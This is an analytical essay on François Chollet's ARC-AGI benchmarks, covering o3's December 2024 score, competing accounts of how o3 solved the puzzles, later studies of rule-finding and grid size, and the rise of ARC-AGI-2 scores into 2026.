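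In his post, Chollet did not revisit his June remark that a score of 80%, achieved fairly, would "quite possibly" mean that AI was on track for AGI. He denied that o3 was AGI, but that left open whether AI was on track to reach it.

By March 2025, ARC Prize was saying that systems like the December o3 had gone from "zero to one" on fluid intelligence, but were very inefficient and needed a lot of human supervision in training to adapt to new domains. It also claimed that ARC-AGI-1 had identified "the exact moment in late 2024" when AI moved beyond memorization. That seems too neat, because o1-preview and Greenblatt's program search had already scored well above GPT-4o. The rise to o3 was the largest so far, but scores had been rising for months.

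### Two predictions

Chollet also predicted that o3 could score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of grid puzzles that ARC Prize was about to release, even with a large amount of computation. He wrote that a smart person would still score over 95% with no training.

The prediction about o3 has held up, although the evidence for the December model is indirect. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, it estimated that this model would score about 4% at the cheaper setting and might reach 15–20% with very high computation, at thousands of dollars per puzzle. ARC Prize, which had also made the prediction, based the estimate on puzzles carried over from the old set to the new one. But even the higher estimate is well below 30%, and the o3 that OpenAI released in April scored under 3%. The prediction covered only o3, not later models.

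No published result settles Chollet's prediction about people. He and his colleagues tested 407 members of the public in 90-minute sessions and paid them $5 for each correct puzzle, plus a fee for attending. On the puzzles that ended up in ARC-AGI-2, participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. ARC Prize published an average score of 60%. But Chollet's prediction was about a smart person, and the sessions were too short to score anyone on a complete set. At the average of 2.7 minutes per puzzle, the 120 puzzles in each evaluation set would take more than five hours.

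At least two people solved each puzzle in those sets, but they weren't the same two people each time. The two testers who scored 97% and 98% had taken the easier ARC-AGI-1. A bright and patient person would probably do much better than 60%, but the testing gives no good reason to expect 95%.

### A test for AGI

In the same post, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize adopted this as its working definition of AGI in March 2025.

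This test is harder to prepare a model for than a benchmark with a fixed set of puzzles, because a company can't prepare for every task that someone might invent next year. Anyone can also refute a claim of AGI with a clear counterexample, without first agreeing on what intelligence is. In December 2024, the puzzles that o3 missed were enough to refute such a claim.

It is much harder to show that a system has passed. If nobody can think of an easy task that defeats an AI system, the system may be general, or the designers may have run out of ideas. The result also depends on what counts as easy. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take people several times as long as ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and the average person fails a large share of them, but ARC Prize still describes them as relatively easy for humans because at least two people solved each one. If designers can only defeat AI by making tasks steadily harder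 for people, the gap between people and AI is closing even while such tasks still exist.

Chollet's wording also leaves out cost. A system that solved every conceivable puzzle at $30,000 each would pass, although ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires learning as efficiently as a human. The foundation partly addressed this by promising to publish a cost with every later score.

Chollet proposed the new test on the day a machine did well on his old one, so critics could fairly ask whether he was moving the goalposts. But he had been saying all year that ARC-AGI-1 could not certify AGI, and he and his colleagues had been working on a successor for about three years. His standard did change in one respect, because he attached more significance to a score of 80% in June than to 87.5% in December.

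### Objections to the result

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 easier puzzles. ARC Prize therefore labeled the model "tuned" and said it had not tested a version without this training. The public training puzzles are separate from the hidden ones, and ARC Prize publishes them for this use, so the LessWrong forum essay *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* is wrong to describe this as training on the test. The foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the purpose of the public training puzzles as exposing test takers to all the Core Knowledge they will need.

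Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, made a better version of the objection in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*. He accepted that the test had followed its own rules, but wrote that people don't need hundreds of practice puzzles and that viewers of the announcement could easily have thought o3 had taken the test without any practice. He wanted to see the same model tested without the ARC training, and said Chollet had publicly agreed that this would have been the best experiment to present.

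The 300 practice puzzles probably don't account for most of the score. Entrants in the 2024 contest had trained small models on far more ARC-style material, and those models still did badly without test-time training. Practicing on 300 puzzles was also within the limits Chollet had described to Patel.

o3's scores on the public evaluation puzzles were seven and four points above its semi-private scores, which is inside the ten-point gap that ARC Prize treats as a warning sign. But this check can't detect practice on generated puzzles that resemble both sets. OpenAI gave no further details of the training, so outsiders could not rule that out. The ARC training also makes it hard to compare o3 with o1-preview's 18%, because some unknown part of the difference may come from practice.

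Other critics objected to the amount of computation. Mitchell wrote on Bluesky that "solving these tasks by brute-force compute defeats the original purpose". She soon decided that "brute force" was the wrong term because a trained model was generating the attempts intelligently, and she preferred "heuristic search".

She understood o3 to choose its answers by vote, which also counts against calling it brute force. Greenblatt's system needed only one good program, because it could test each one on the demonstration pairs. A vote has no such check, so it returns the right grid only if that grid is one of the model's most common answers. More samples don't help a model that usually makes the same mistake. If she was right, o3's score of 87.5% means that it favored the correct answer on most of the puzzles. Its cost remains a serious objection to calling it intelligent in Chollet's sense, because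 he measures intelligence by efficiency. Chollet accepted this objection, and from then on ARC Prize required every result to include its cost.

Mitchell was more concerned about whether o3 had used the abstractions that the puzzles were meant to test. She recalled a neural network that had learned to play the video game Breakout extremely well. When researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, it did far worse, apparently because it had learned particular arrangements of pixels and not the idea of a paddle. She wanted to see o3 attempt variations of the puzzles it had solved and apply the same concepts in other settings, neither of which the December results covered.

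OpenAI's control over the test is a weaker reason for doubt. OpenAI chose the two settings, and ARC Prize published no results for a single sample or for any number between 6 and 1,024. Outsiders couldn't test other settings because they had no access to the model. But o3 scored high at both settings, and ARC Prize released the prompt and o3's attempts from the expensive run for anyone to examine.

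The charts that accompanied the announcement were more misleading. According to Marcus, a Google DeepMind researcher complained that both OpenAI's chart and Chollet's omitted rival results, including one from an MIT lab that fell about halfway between o1 and o3. The omissions made the advance look bigger than it was, since the 6-sample score was 58 points above o1-preview's but only 22 above that of Berman's entry. Chollet wrote in his post that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could already score 81% on the private set.

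Chollet's claim was about the GPT family, though, and the jump within that family was real. The rival systems also used software written specially for ARC, while OpenAI gave o3 a very simple prompt.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 to the public on April 16, 2025, and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December. ARC Prize then began calling the December model o3-preview. A week after the release, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported the released model's scores.

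| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private |
|---|---|---|
| December o3, 6 samples | 75.7% | about 4% (estimate) |
| December o3, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | up to 15–20% (estimate) |
| Released o3, low reasoning | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released o3, medium reasoning | 53% | 2.9% |

The medium run returned answers for only 93 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. At the high reasoning setting, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 before failing or timing out. It got 82% of those right, close to the December scores, but the puzzles it answered first tended to be easier, so ARC Prize left the high setting off its leaderboard. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. Chollet and his colleagues don't treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as meaningful, so neither of the released model's results on that benchmark can be distinguished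 from luck.

OpenAI said the released o3 differed from the version tested in December in that it accepted images as well as text, was tuned for chat and other products, and had less computing power available when answering. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, OpenAI also said that it was smaller and had a different architecture. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC puzzles, even the public training set, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are widely available online.

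That makes the released model the closest thing to the experiment Marcus had asked for, but it is a poor substitute. The released model at its medium setting scored 23 points lower than the December model at its cheaper setting. The lack of ARC training could account for most of that drop or almost none of it, because the model's size and computing budget also changed.

Even so, 53% was about three times o1-preview's score, from a model that had no direct training on the puzzles. ARC Prize said models that write a single chain of thought typically stalled at around 30% on ARC-AGI-1, and that o3's result was hard to explain by scaling up earlier models. The retest therefore supports Chollet's central concession, that OpenAI's models could now adapt to some puzzles they had not seen, but it gives much less support to his remark about approaching human-level performance. In April 2025, the o3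 available to customers did about as well on ARC-AGI-1 as Berman's contest entry had the year before.

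## How o3 solved the puzzles: program search or ordinary text generation

In his post for ARC Prize, Chollet based his explanation of the December o3's result on what he acknowledged was speculation about how it worked. He thought o3 could adapt to new puzzles because it ran a program search guided by a language model. Several OpenAI employees and outside researchers thought o3 was just a language model that OpenAI had trained further and then sampled many times.

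### Chollet's conjecture

Chollet still held that a base language model has plenty of stored programs but no way to recombine them. He thought o3 did the recombining in plain language. Spelled out step by step, his account runs roughly as follows:

1. The base language model reads the demonstration pairs and proposes chains of thought. Each chain describes the steps that turn an input grid into an output grid, so it is a program written in English instead of Python.
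2. A second model, the evaluator, judges how promising each chain looks.
3. The system pursues the promising chains, drops the others and sometimes backtracks to try a different continuation.
4. The language model carries out the steps of the best chain on the test input and writes down the resulting grid.

In the invented puzzle from earlier, one chain might begin by rotating the grid a quarter turn and another by reversing each row. A good evaluator would give the rotation a low score because it doesn't fit the second example. The system would then continue with the other chain, and the model itself would reverse each row of the test grid, digit by digit.

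Chollet compared the process to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero picks its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more time on those that a neural network rates highly. Chollet also recalled that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had hinted in 2023 that the company was researching this combination. He thought this kind of search would explain the expense, because exploring an enormous number of paths could easily use tens of millions of tokens on one puzzle.

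Chollet called o3 a form of "deep learning-guided program search", the approach he had been recommending as the best path to AGI. If he was right, o3's success supported his own research program as well as OpenAI's.

### Where o3 fell short of his ideal

Chollet named two differences between the system he imagined inside o3 and the one he had wanted. One is that the imagined system's programs are English descriptions, which can't be executed, so another model has to judge them. Greenblatt's software, by contrast, could run its Python programs on the demonstrations and discard the failures. Chollet warned that the judging model might make mistakes on problems unlike those it had trained on, which are the problems ARC is supposed to contain.

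This is a weakness, but the contrast is less sharp than Chollet made it. A reasoning model can check a rule against the demonstrations within its own text. However, the same model applies the rule and judges the result, so a mistake in copying digits can make a correct rule look wrong.

Researchers also continued to use program search that does not depend on a model's own judgment. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the year's defining theme as the "refinement loop", which repeatedly improves a program for a single puzzle.

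Chollet also criticized o3's training. AlphaZero taught itself to generate and evaluate moves, but he believed o3 relied on chains of thought that human experts had written or labeled. If so, it could become good at reasoning only in areas where people had supplied examples of good reasoning. He offered no evidence that OpenAI had trained o3 this way, and within weeks outsiders could use another company's model to test whether such training was necessary.

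### The rival account

Nat McAleese of OpenAI, whose comments appear in *o3 oh my*, a roundup of reactions to the announcement, said that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and that OpenAI had made o3 by scaling up the reinforcement learning. His colleague Brandon McKinzie said the prompt used the first format he had thought looked clean. Rythm Garg, also at OpenAI, said that ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training material and that the team had not been thinking about ARC when it trained the model.

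These people were in a position to know, though they also had reasons to present o3 as a general system. McAleese's remark was mainly about training. He did not describe in it what OpenAI's software did with the model at test time, which is when Chollet thought the search happened.

In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), published on the day of the announcement, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, agreed with Mitchell that o3's final answer was probably the most common of the many it generated at test time. He saw no sign that anything but a single language model produced them. He called the references to tree search "misguided, but understandable", and said he had made the same mistake about o1.

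Lambert argued partly that OpenAI already used majority voting. One of its charts for o1 showed accuracy both on a single attempt and by majority vote over 64 attempts. The research firm SemiAnalysis had reported that o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1, also chose the most common of several parallel answers. According to figures Lambert took from Knoop, o1 scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 at its high setting and o1 pro about 50%. If SemiAnalysis was right, voting may explain much of that gain without a new kind of model.

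Lambert also thought three months was a short time to build something fundamentally different from o1. He thought the simplest explanation was that o3 used the same design and training method at a larger scale, perhaps with a bigger base model, though he acknowledged that there was "definitely uncertainty" about the details. Others in the roundup were divided. The researcher known as Davidad said that o1 did no tree search when answering, but that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether o3 did.

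### The token arithmetic

Lambert first estimated the length of o3's answers from their price. ARC Prize's chart suggested roughly $5,000 per puzzle at the expensive setting, and o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, so o3 seemed to be producing about 80 million tokens per puzzle. No model could write that much in a single response, so people began to speculate about elaborate search. But the total was divided among 1,024 samples, or about 78,000 tokens each, which a single model could plausibly write.

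He then noticed that ARC Prize had published token counts, which make the estimate unnecessary. For the 100 semi-private puzzles:

```
6 samples:          33,500,000 / (100 × 6)      ≈ 55,800 tokens per sample
1,024 samples:   5,700,000,000 / (100 × 1,024)  ≈ 55,700 tokens per sample
```

The two figures are almost identical, as one would expect if each sample was a separate run of the same process and the setting changed only the number of runs. At about 56,000 tokens each, 1,024 attempts add up to 57 million, which accounts for the tens of millions of tokens that Chollet attributed to search. An attempt of that length was long for the time, but not extremely so, since o1 at its high setting used 22,000 tokens per puzzle in ARC Prize's tests.

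The cheaper run is especially hard to reconcile with a search through a vast number of possible programs. It scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, and another 1,018 attempts per puzzle added only about 12 points.

But the arithmetic doesn't rule out a search inside each sample. The average of 56,000 tokens per sample could come from one long chain of thought, or from a small tree of shorter chains from which an evaluator picked the best. ARC Prize reported 1.3 minutes per puzzle for the cheaper run. A single chain of 56,000 tokens would need more than 700 tokens a second to finish in that time, which would have been very fast for a large model. The most likely explanation is that the reported time is an average over puzzles that ran in parallel, but branching within each sample would also shorten the time.

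The token counts also don't show how OpenAI chose among the samples. It could have taken a vote or used an evaluator, as Chollet's account requires, and writing the answers would have used the same number of tokens in both cases.

For the 400 public puzzles, the same division gives about 46,000 tokens per sample in the cheaper run and only 23,000 in the expensive one. Independent attempts at the same puzzles should have had about the same average length in both runs. Either one of the published counts is wrong or incomplete, or the system behaved differently with a larger budget. Lambert's reading fits the semi-private figures very well, but nobody has explained the public ones.

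### R1-Zero and human-labeled reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero, whose weights anyone could download. DeepSeek used supervised examples of reasoning in training R1, but trained R1-Zero from its base language model by reinforcement learning alone, on subjects such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the answer. R1-Zero received no human-labeled chains of thought, so it directly tested Chollet's complaint that models like o3 depended on them.

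ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) compared the two DeepSeek models with OpenAI's models on the semi-private puzzles. The last two columns give ARC Prize's classification, which is guesswork for OpenAI's models because the company had not published the details.

| System | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Human-labeled reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 | No | No |
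| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | Yes | No |
| o1, low | 20.5% | 7,000 | Yes | No |
| o1, medium | 31% | 13,000 | Yes | No |
| o1, high | 35% | 22,000 | Yes | No |
| December o3, 6 samples | 75.7% | 335,000 | Yes | Yes |
| December o3, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 57 million | Yes | Yes |

R1-Zero and R1 scored less than two points apart, a difference too small to interpret on 100 puzzles. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, they scored 71% and 76%, while the base model scored about 40%. DeepSeek had reported that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, but ARC Prize saw little sign of this on its puzzles. ARC Prize concluded that models don't need human-labeled reasoning in areas where answers are easy to verify.

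This is good evidence that Chollet's complaint about labels does not apply to reasoning models in general. R1-Zero produced its own chains of thought, and reinforcement learning strengthened the kinds that led to correct answers. That is much closer to AlphaZero's self-teaching than Chollet had thought such systems could come, although R1-Zero, unlike AlphaZero, started from a base model trained on an enormous amount of human reasoning.

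The result is much weaker as evidence about o3, because R1-Zero scored 14% and o3 scored 75.7%. R1-Zero might have hit a ceiling that OpenAI avoided by using labeled examples. ARC Prize still believed that human labels were necessary to make reasoning work across more domains, yet it predicted that a scaled-up R1-Zero would beat ARC-AGI-1 without them. These two views are hard to reconcile if ARC-AGI-1 tests general reasoning.

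### Grid size

Chollet and Lambert both assume that o3's gain came from better reasoning. Mikel Bober-Irizar, who writes as anokas, argued in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* that much of the gain may have come from reading and writing larger grids without mistakes.

Bober-Irizar sorted the public puzzles by the total number of cells in their training grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles and struggled on those with more than about 512 cells. For o3 the limit seemed to be around 4,096. Most ARC puzzles cluster around 1,024 cells, so raising a model's limit past that figure would greatly improve its score, even if its reasoning had improved only a little. Grid size made no such difference to the online workers in the New York University study. Bober-Irizar found that o3 did better than the average worker on small puzzles and worse on the largest.

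He then tested the effect directly with o1-mini, since he had no access to o3. He reran 57 puzzles that the model had solved in ARC Prize's tests, and it solved 39 at the first attempt. He then doubled every row and column in those 39, which quadruples the number of cells but leaves the rule essentially the same. The model solved 8 of the enlarged versions. Some loss was likely by chance, since o1-mini had just failed 18 of the 57 puzzles it had solved before, but at that rate it would still have solved about 27 of the 39.

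Language models struggle with these puzzles partly because they receive a grid as one long line of tokens, so two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart. Bober-Irizar had found earlier that letting models try each puzzle both row by row and column by column could as much as double their scores. Even o3 sometimes seemed to have the right idea and then left out a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

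These findings weaken Chollet's reply to people who blamed the low scores on the format. He had argued that models could evidently read the grids because, after extra training, they solved variations of puzzles they knew. But a model may read a small grid and lose track of a large one. If so, the scores before o3 understated what language models could do, and the jump to 75.7% overstated the change. Bober-Irizar drew both conclusions. He also thought it reasonable to expect a general system to handle larger grids, so the failures still count against the models. But they may reflect poor attention to detail rather than an inability to form a new rule.

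### Whether the models find the intended rules

Melanie Mitchell had wanted to know whether o3 used the ideas that the puzzles were meant to test. She and her colleagues later studied this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), using OpenAI's released version of o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They gave the models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, which covers 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They asked for the rule in words as well as the output grid, and scored only one attempt at each puzzle.

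When given the puzzles as digits, o3 solved 75.6% of them with access to Python and 77.1% without it. People who saw the same puzzles as pictures solved 73%. GPT-4o, which answers without a long reasoning stage, solved 14.6% at best.

The researchers then read the rules and sorted them by hand. A rule could capture the intended idea, fit the demonstrations by some other route, or fail to fit them. For grids that were correct, the results with Python were:

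| | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Wrong rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or beside the point, against about 7% for people. Leaving out the rules that the researchers couldn't classify raises the human figure to 9%. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each color, and removing the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations by coincidence but gives the wrong answer on the test. The color numbers are arbitrary labels that a person looking at the picture doesn't see.

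The classification involves judgment, though four raters working independently on a subset agreed about 85% of the time. A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the grid. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule at least matched its grid, and o3's did in 98% of cases.

These results don't fit well with Chollet's old view that the models only reuse patterns. Gemini probably had no stored procedure for deleting the two smallest shapes with ties broken by color number, and seems to have built one for that puzzle. The models were constructing new rules, often from features that people would consider irrelevant. Relying on such features is a failure of abstraction and suggests that the solutions would transfer poorly to related cases, but a pure "memorize, fetch, apply" system should not have been able to construct new rules at all.

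When o3's grid was wrong, its rule fitted all the demonstrations in an unintended way in 52% of cases and captured the intended idea in another 9%. Running those rules on the demonstrations, as Greenblatt's software did with its programs, would not have exposed the error. The lack of execution that Chollet criticized in o3 is therefore only part of the problem. The model also has to choose among several rules that fit the demonstrations, and it often chooses one that a person would not.

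In a preliminary experiment, the same team replaced the ten digits in the public evaluation puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?". They ran GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, twice on each version. Its average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2, so it kept most of its ability despite the arbitrary change of notation. The researchers suspected that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digits. Strings of punctuation may also be harder for models to read.

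With images as input, by contrast, o3 solved only 29.2% of the ConceptARC puzzles even when it could use Python, yet it stated the intended rule for 40%. Its score therefore understated how often it had found the right idea.

### Trial and error

The strongest attempt to explain away o3's score came from Pfister and Jud of Lab42, a Swiss institute that had run earlier ARC contests. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they accepted Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence but argued that his puzzles don't measure intelligence very well.

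They concluded that o3 owed its score to stored knowledge and massive trial and error, not intelligence, for two reasons. First, every ARC rule combines basic operations from a small set, so a solver never has to work out how to represent the problem, which is often the hard part in real life. Second, the demonstration pairs come with answers, so a solver can test any number of candidate rules before submitting one. Most problems outside ARC don't allow this. For example, pressing the wrong buttons on an unfamiliar coffee machine spoils the drink.

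Their criticism of the benchmark is reasonable and applies to any solver. Their conclusion about o3 depends on how o3 worked. For this they relied on Chollet's description of a search through an enormous number of paths, which he had labeled as speculation. If Lambert was right, o3 did no such search. o3 scored 75.7% with six samples, which is hard to call massive trialing, although each sample was long enough for o3 to consider many candidate rules. The ConceptARC study also suggests that testing rules against the demonstrations often isn't enough, because so many unintended rules pass.

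### Models that anyone can inspect

OpenAI's secrecy about o3 matters less once open-weight models do something similar. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles in the style of ConceptARC by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. They used it to make 1,600 puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs, and reviewed every puzzle by hand. They then tested open-weight reasoning models using the ordinary settings their developers recommend.

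The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It found the center of a pattern in 83% of cases but got only 33% on puzzles about counting. Small, older reasoning models did very badly, and Qwen3-8B got 4%.

These models generate text one token at a time, and the researchers added no evaluator or tree search, so Chollet's account of o3 can't explain the scores. The puzzles are simpler than most of ARC-AGI-1, and the developers may have trained their models on plenty of similar material, so 63.5% here is a weaker result than the December o3's. But a frozen language model that writes out its reasoning can solve most of a large set of puzzles that did not exist when it was trained.

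Even the best model solved the puzzles unreliably, passing fewer than 24% of them when it had to solve all ten test grids of each. With a 63.5% success rate per grid, it would have passed about 1% of the puzzles if its successes were independent, and about 63.5% if it had either mastered or completely missed each rule. The actual result falls between the two, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the model half-understood the rules or applied good rules carelessly.

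Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity and found that puzzles clustered by the operation they required, such as recoloring, removing or moving objects, even when the rules and scenes were quite different. The puzzles did not cluster by the broader ideas behind ConceptARC, such as containment. This is roughly what one would expect if the models held a stock of reusable operations, as Chollet had always said they did. It does not show how the models combine these operations.

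### Revision or vindication

How much of his view Chollet had to give up in December 2024 depends on how o3 worked. If it was a language model inside a program search, with a separate evaluator, then most of what he had told Patel in June stands. Base language models fetch stored programs and needed an added mechanism to recombine them, and OpenAI had found one. His remark that "architecture is everything" and his expectation that leading AI systems would soon include program synthesis would both be fair. o3 would have proved him right, though sooner than he had expected.

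If o3 was a language model that OpenAI had trained further by reinforcement learning and sampled many times, much of Chollet's claim failed. Such a model is still the "big parametric curve" that he had called intrinsically limited. Its weights are fixed when it answers, and it produces text the same way GPT-4 does. That would leave the narrower claim that training ever larger models to predict text, and having them answer directly, was not enough, which Patel's optimistic friends already accepted.

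Chollet could reply that the distinction is artificial, because a chain of thought that proposes a quarter turn, checks it against an example and drops it is searching for a program, whether or not OpenAI built a separate module for this. The reply has some merit, and ARC Prize had described o1's intermediate steps in similar terms. But on this definition, any model that reasons before it answers is a program-search system. Chollet's claim that language models need program search would then be compatible with the success of almost any reasoning model, and would no longer support his advice that the field should look for a different type of model. OpenAI's staff also say they rewarded correct reasoning, which is the route Patel's friends had proposed.

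ARC Prize's classification fits poorly with the view that o3 used program search and so vindicated Chollet. It listed o1 as doing no search, yet o1 scored 35%, seven times GPT-4o's score, so some of the adaptation that Chollet attributed to search had arrived without it. Together with the token arithmetic, the statements from OpenAI and the later results from open models, this makes it considerably more likely that o3 solved the puzzles by ordinary text generation, though this is not certain for the December model. If it did, the December post conceded more than Chollet acknowledged, because a language model had acquired an ability that he had said would require a different type of model.

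## 2025 to early 2026: ARC-AGI-2 and the narrower skeptical claim

By early 2025 Chollet had narrowed his skepticism and no longer claimed that language models can't adapt to new problems. He now held that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1 has some fluid intelligence, that training ever larger models to predict text does not produce it, and that intelligence also means needing little data and computation. He also moved his forecast for AGI closer that year.

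*ARC Prize 2025*, which he published with Knoop and two colleagues in January 2026, credits reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", which leaves open how much they have. ARC Prize had already said at the launch of ARC-AGI-2 that beating the first test showed only a "binary level" of fluid intelligence, so a high score on it could not measure how much a system had. But the same report treats the invention of chain-of-thought reasoning as equal in importance to that of the transformer, the neural-network design behind all the large language models discussed here, although eighteen months earlier Chollet had called language models an off-ramp from the path to AGI.

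The claim about text prediction has held up best. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large base model, scored 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 the year before. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote in spring 2026 that the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, though it gave no scores. By then few people disputed the point, because every leading company was selling reasoning models.

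### Two kinds of abstraction

In talks during 2024 and 2025, Chollet used "abstraction" to mean finding what different cases have in common. He distinguished two kinds of it to explain what he thought scaling had missed.

Pattern-like abstraction compares things by overall similarity, on a continuous scale. People use it to recognize a face or sense that a sentence sounds wrong. Program-like abstraction compares structures exactly. People use it to notice that sorting a hand of cards and sorting letters by date follow the same steps. In the invented flip puzzle, seeing at a glance that the colored cells have moved sideways is pattern-like, while finding the rule "reverse every row" and checking it against every cell is program-like.

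He thought neural networks were good at the first kind and poor at the second, and that ordinary program search had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. He wanted to combine the two methods in the neural-guided search he had first suggested in 2019.

Chollet and Knoop founded a research company, Ndea, in January 2025 to build such a system. The system is meant to write a new program for each task and keep useful pieces in a library for later ones, much as in Chollet's 2019 sketch of an ARC solver. Ndea gives Chollet a stake in the view that bigger language models are not enough, and he also helps design the best-known test of that view. He held the view for years before founding Ndea, so his stake is no reason to dismiss it, but his organization's judgments about rival systems need checking against other people's results.

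### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

ARC-AGI-2 kept the colored grids, the handful of examples and the restriction to Core Knowledge. ARC Prize threw out every old puzzle that any team had solved in the 2020 contest, since brute-force search could evidently solve those. Chollet and colleagues then wrote new puzzles with larger grids and more objects, and built several kinds of difficulty into them:

- Some puzzles apply several rules at once. In one, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, rescales the shapes and fits each into the hole that matches it.
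- Some have steps that depend on earlier steps, as when each object's position follows from where the last one landed.
- In others, context decides how a rule applies. The solver stacks shapes on the left or on the right according to the color of their outlines.
- Some puzzles define their own symbols. In one, rectangles with holes form a key that gives the color for every shape with the same number of holes.

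An ARC-AGI-2 version of the invented puzzle might flip the grid only when the corner cell is blue, then recolor each shape according to a key at the edge. ARC Prize reported that reasoning models could find and apply a single global rule but failed when rules interacted. The models detected a symbol's symmetry but did not treat the symbol as representing something.

At first, high scores on ARC-AGI-1 did not carry over to ARC-AGI-2. The program search that won the 2020 contest fell from 17% on the first test to 1.6% on the second, and the 2024 winners, the ARChitects, fell from 56% to 2.5%. The released o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. None of these ARC-AGI-2 scores is distinguishable from luck.

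Chollet and colleagues also matched the public, semi-private and private sets so that people's average accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. This corrected a flaw in ARC-AGI-1, whose sets differed in difficulty. It also meant that a model trained on puzzles like the public ones was being trained on puzzles like the hidden ones.

### How well people did

ARC Prize lists two human scores, 100% for a panel and 60% for the average person. The panel's score is 100% because ARC Prize dropped any puzzle that fewer than two people had solved, not because any one person solved every puzzle.

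The average human score on ARC-AGI-2 depends on how it is calculated. Participants got 66% of test grids right on the final puzzles, but the same sessions give 62% if the dropped puzzles are included and 75% if the results are averaged by puzzle. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, calls the leaderboard misleading and gives a figure of about 53%, based on an interpretation of the technical paper. The researchers counted every puzzle that someone looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt, so people who looked briefly at a hard puzzle and moved on lowered the average.

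A model that scores above 60% has therefore done better than a member of the public working quickly for $5 a puzzle. That is a weaker standard than the 95% Chollet had predicted a smart person would score.

### The climb to 85%

| When | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5 (base model) | 0.0% | $0.29 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 15.9% | |
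| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 9.9% | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 |
| Early 2026 | Land's ensemble of three models | 72.9% | $38.90 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | |
| By June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | |

The figures come from sources of different quality. ARC Prize (2025) verified the Claude Opus 4.5 and Poetiq results. The figures for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 are from AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. Google announced Deep Think's score. The GPT-5.5 score is from LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI v2*, a list last updated in June 2026 with no results marked as verified.

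Even with some allowance for that, models went from nothing to about 85% in little more than a year. ARC-AGI-1 had lasted five years. 85% is also the threshold for ARC Prize's $700,000 grand prize, but a commercial model can't win it, because contest entries must still run offline and entrants must publish their code. The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24%.

On its page for the benchmark, ARC Prize had said that "log-linear scaling is insufficient to beat ARC-AGI-2", meaning that nobody would get there by repeatedly doubling the computation for a few more points each time. It is hard to say whether that was right, because companies don't disclose what changed from one model to the next. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that both solved, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, so Google's stronger mode used more computation. But heavy spending can't explain Gemini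 3 Pro's score of 31% at 81 cents.

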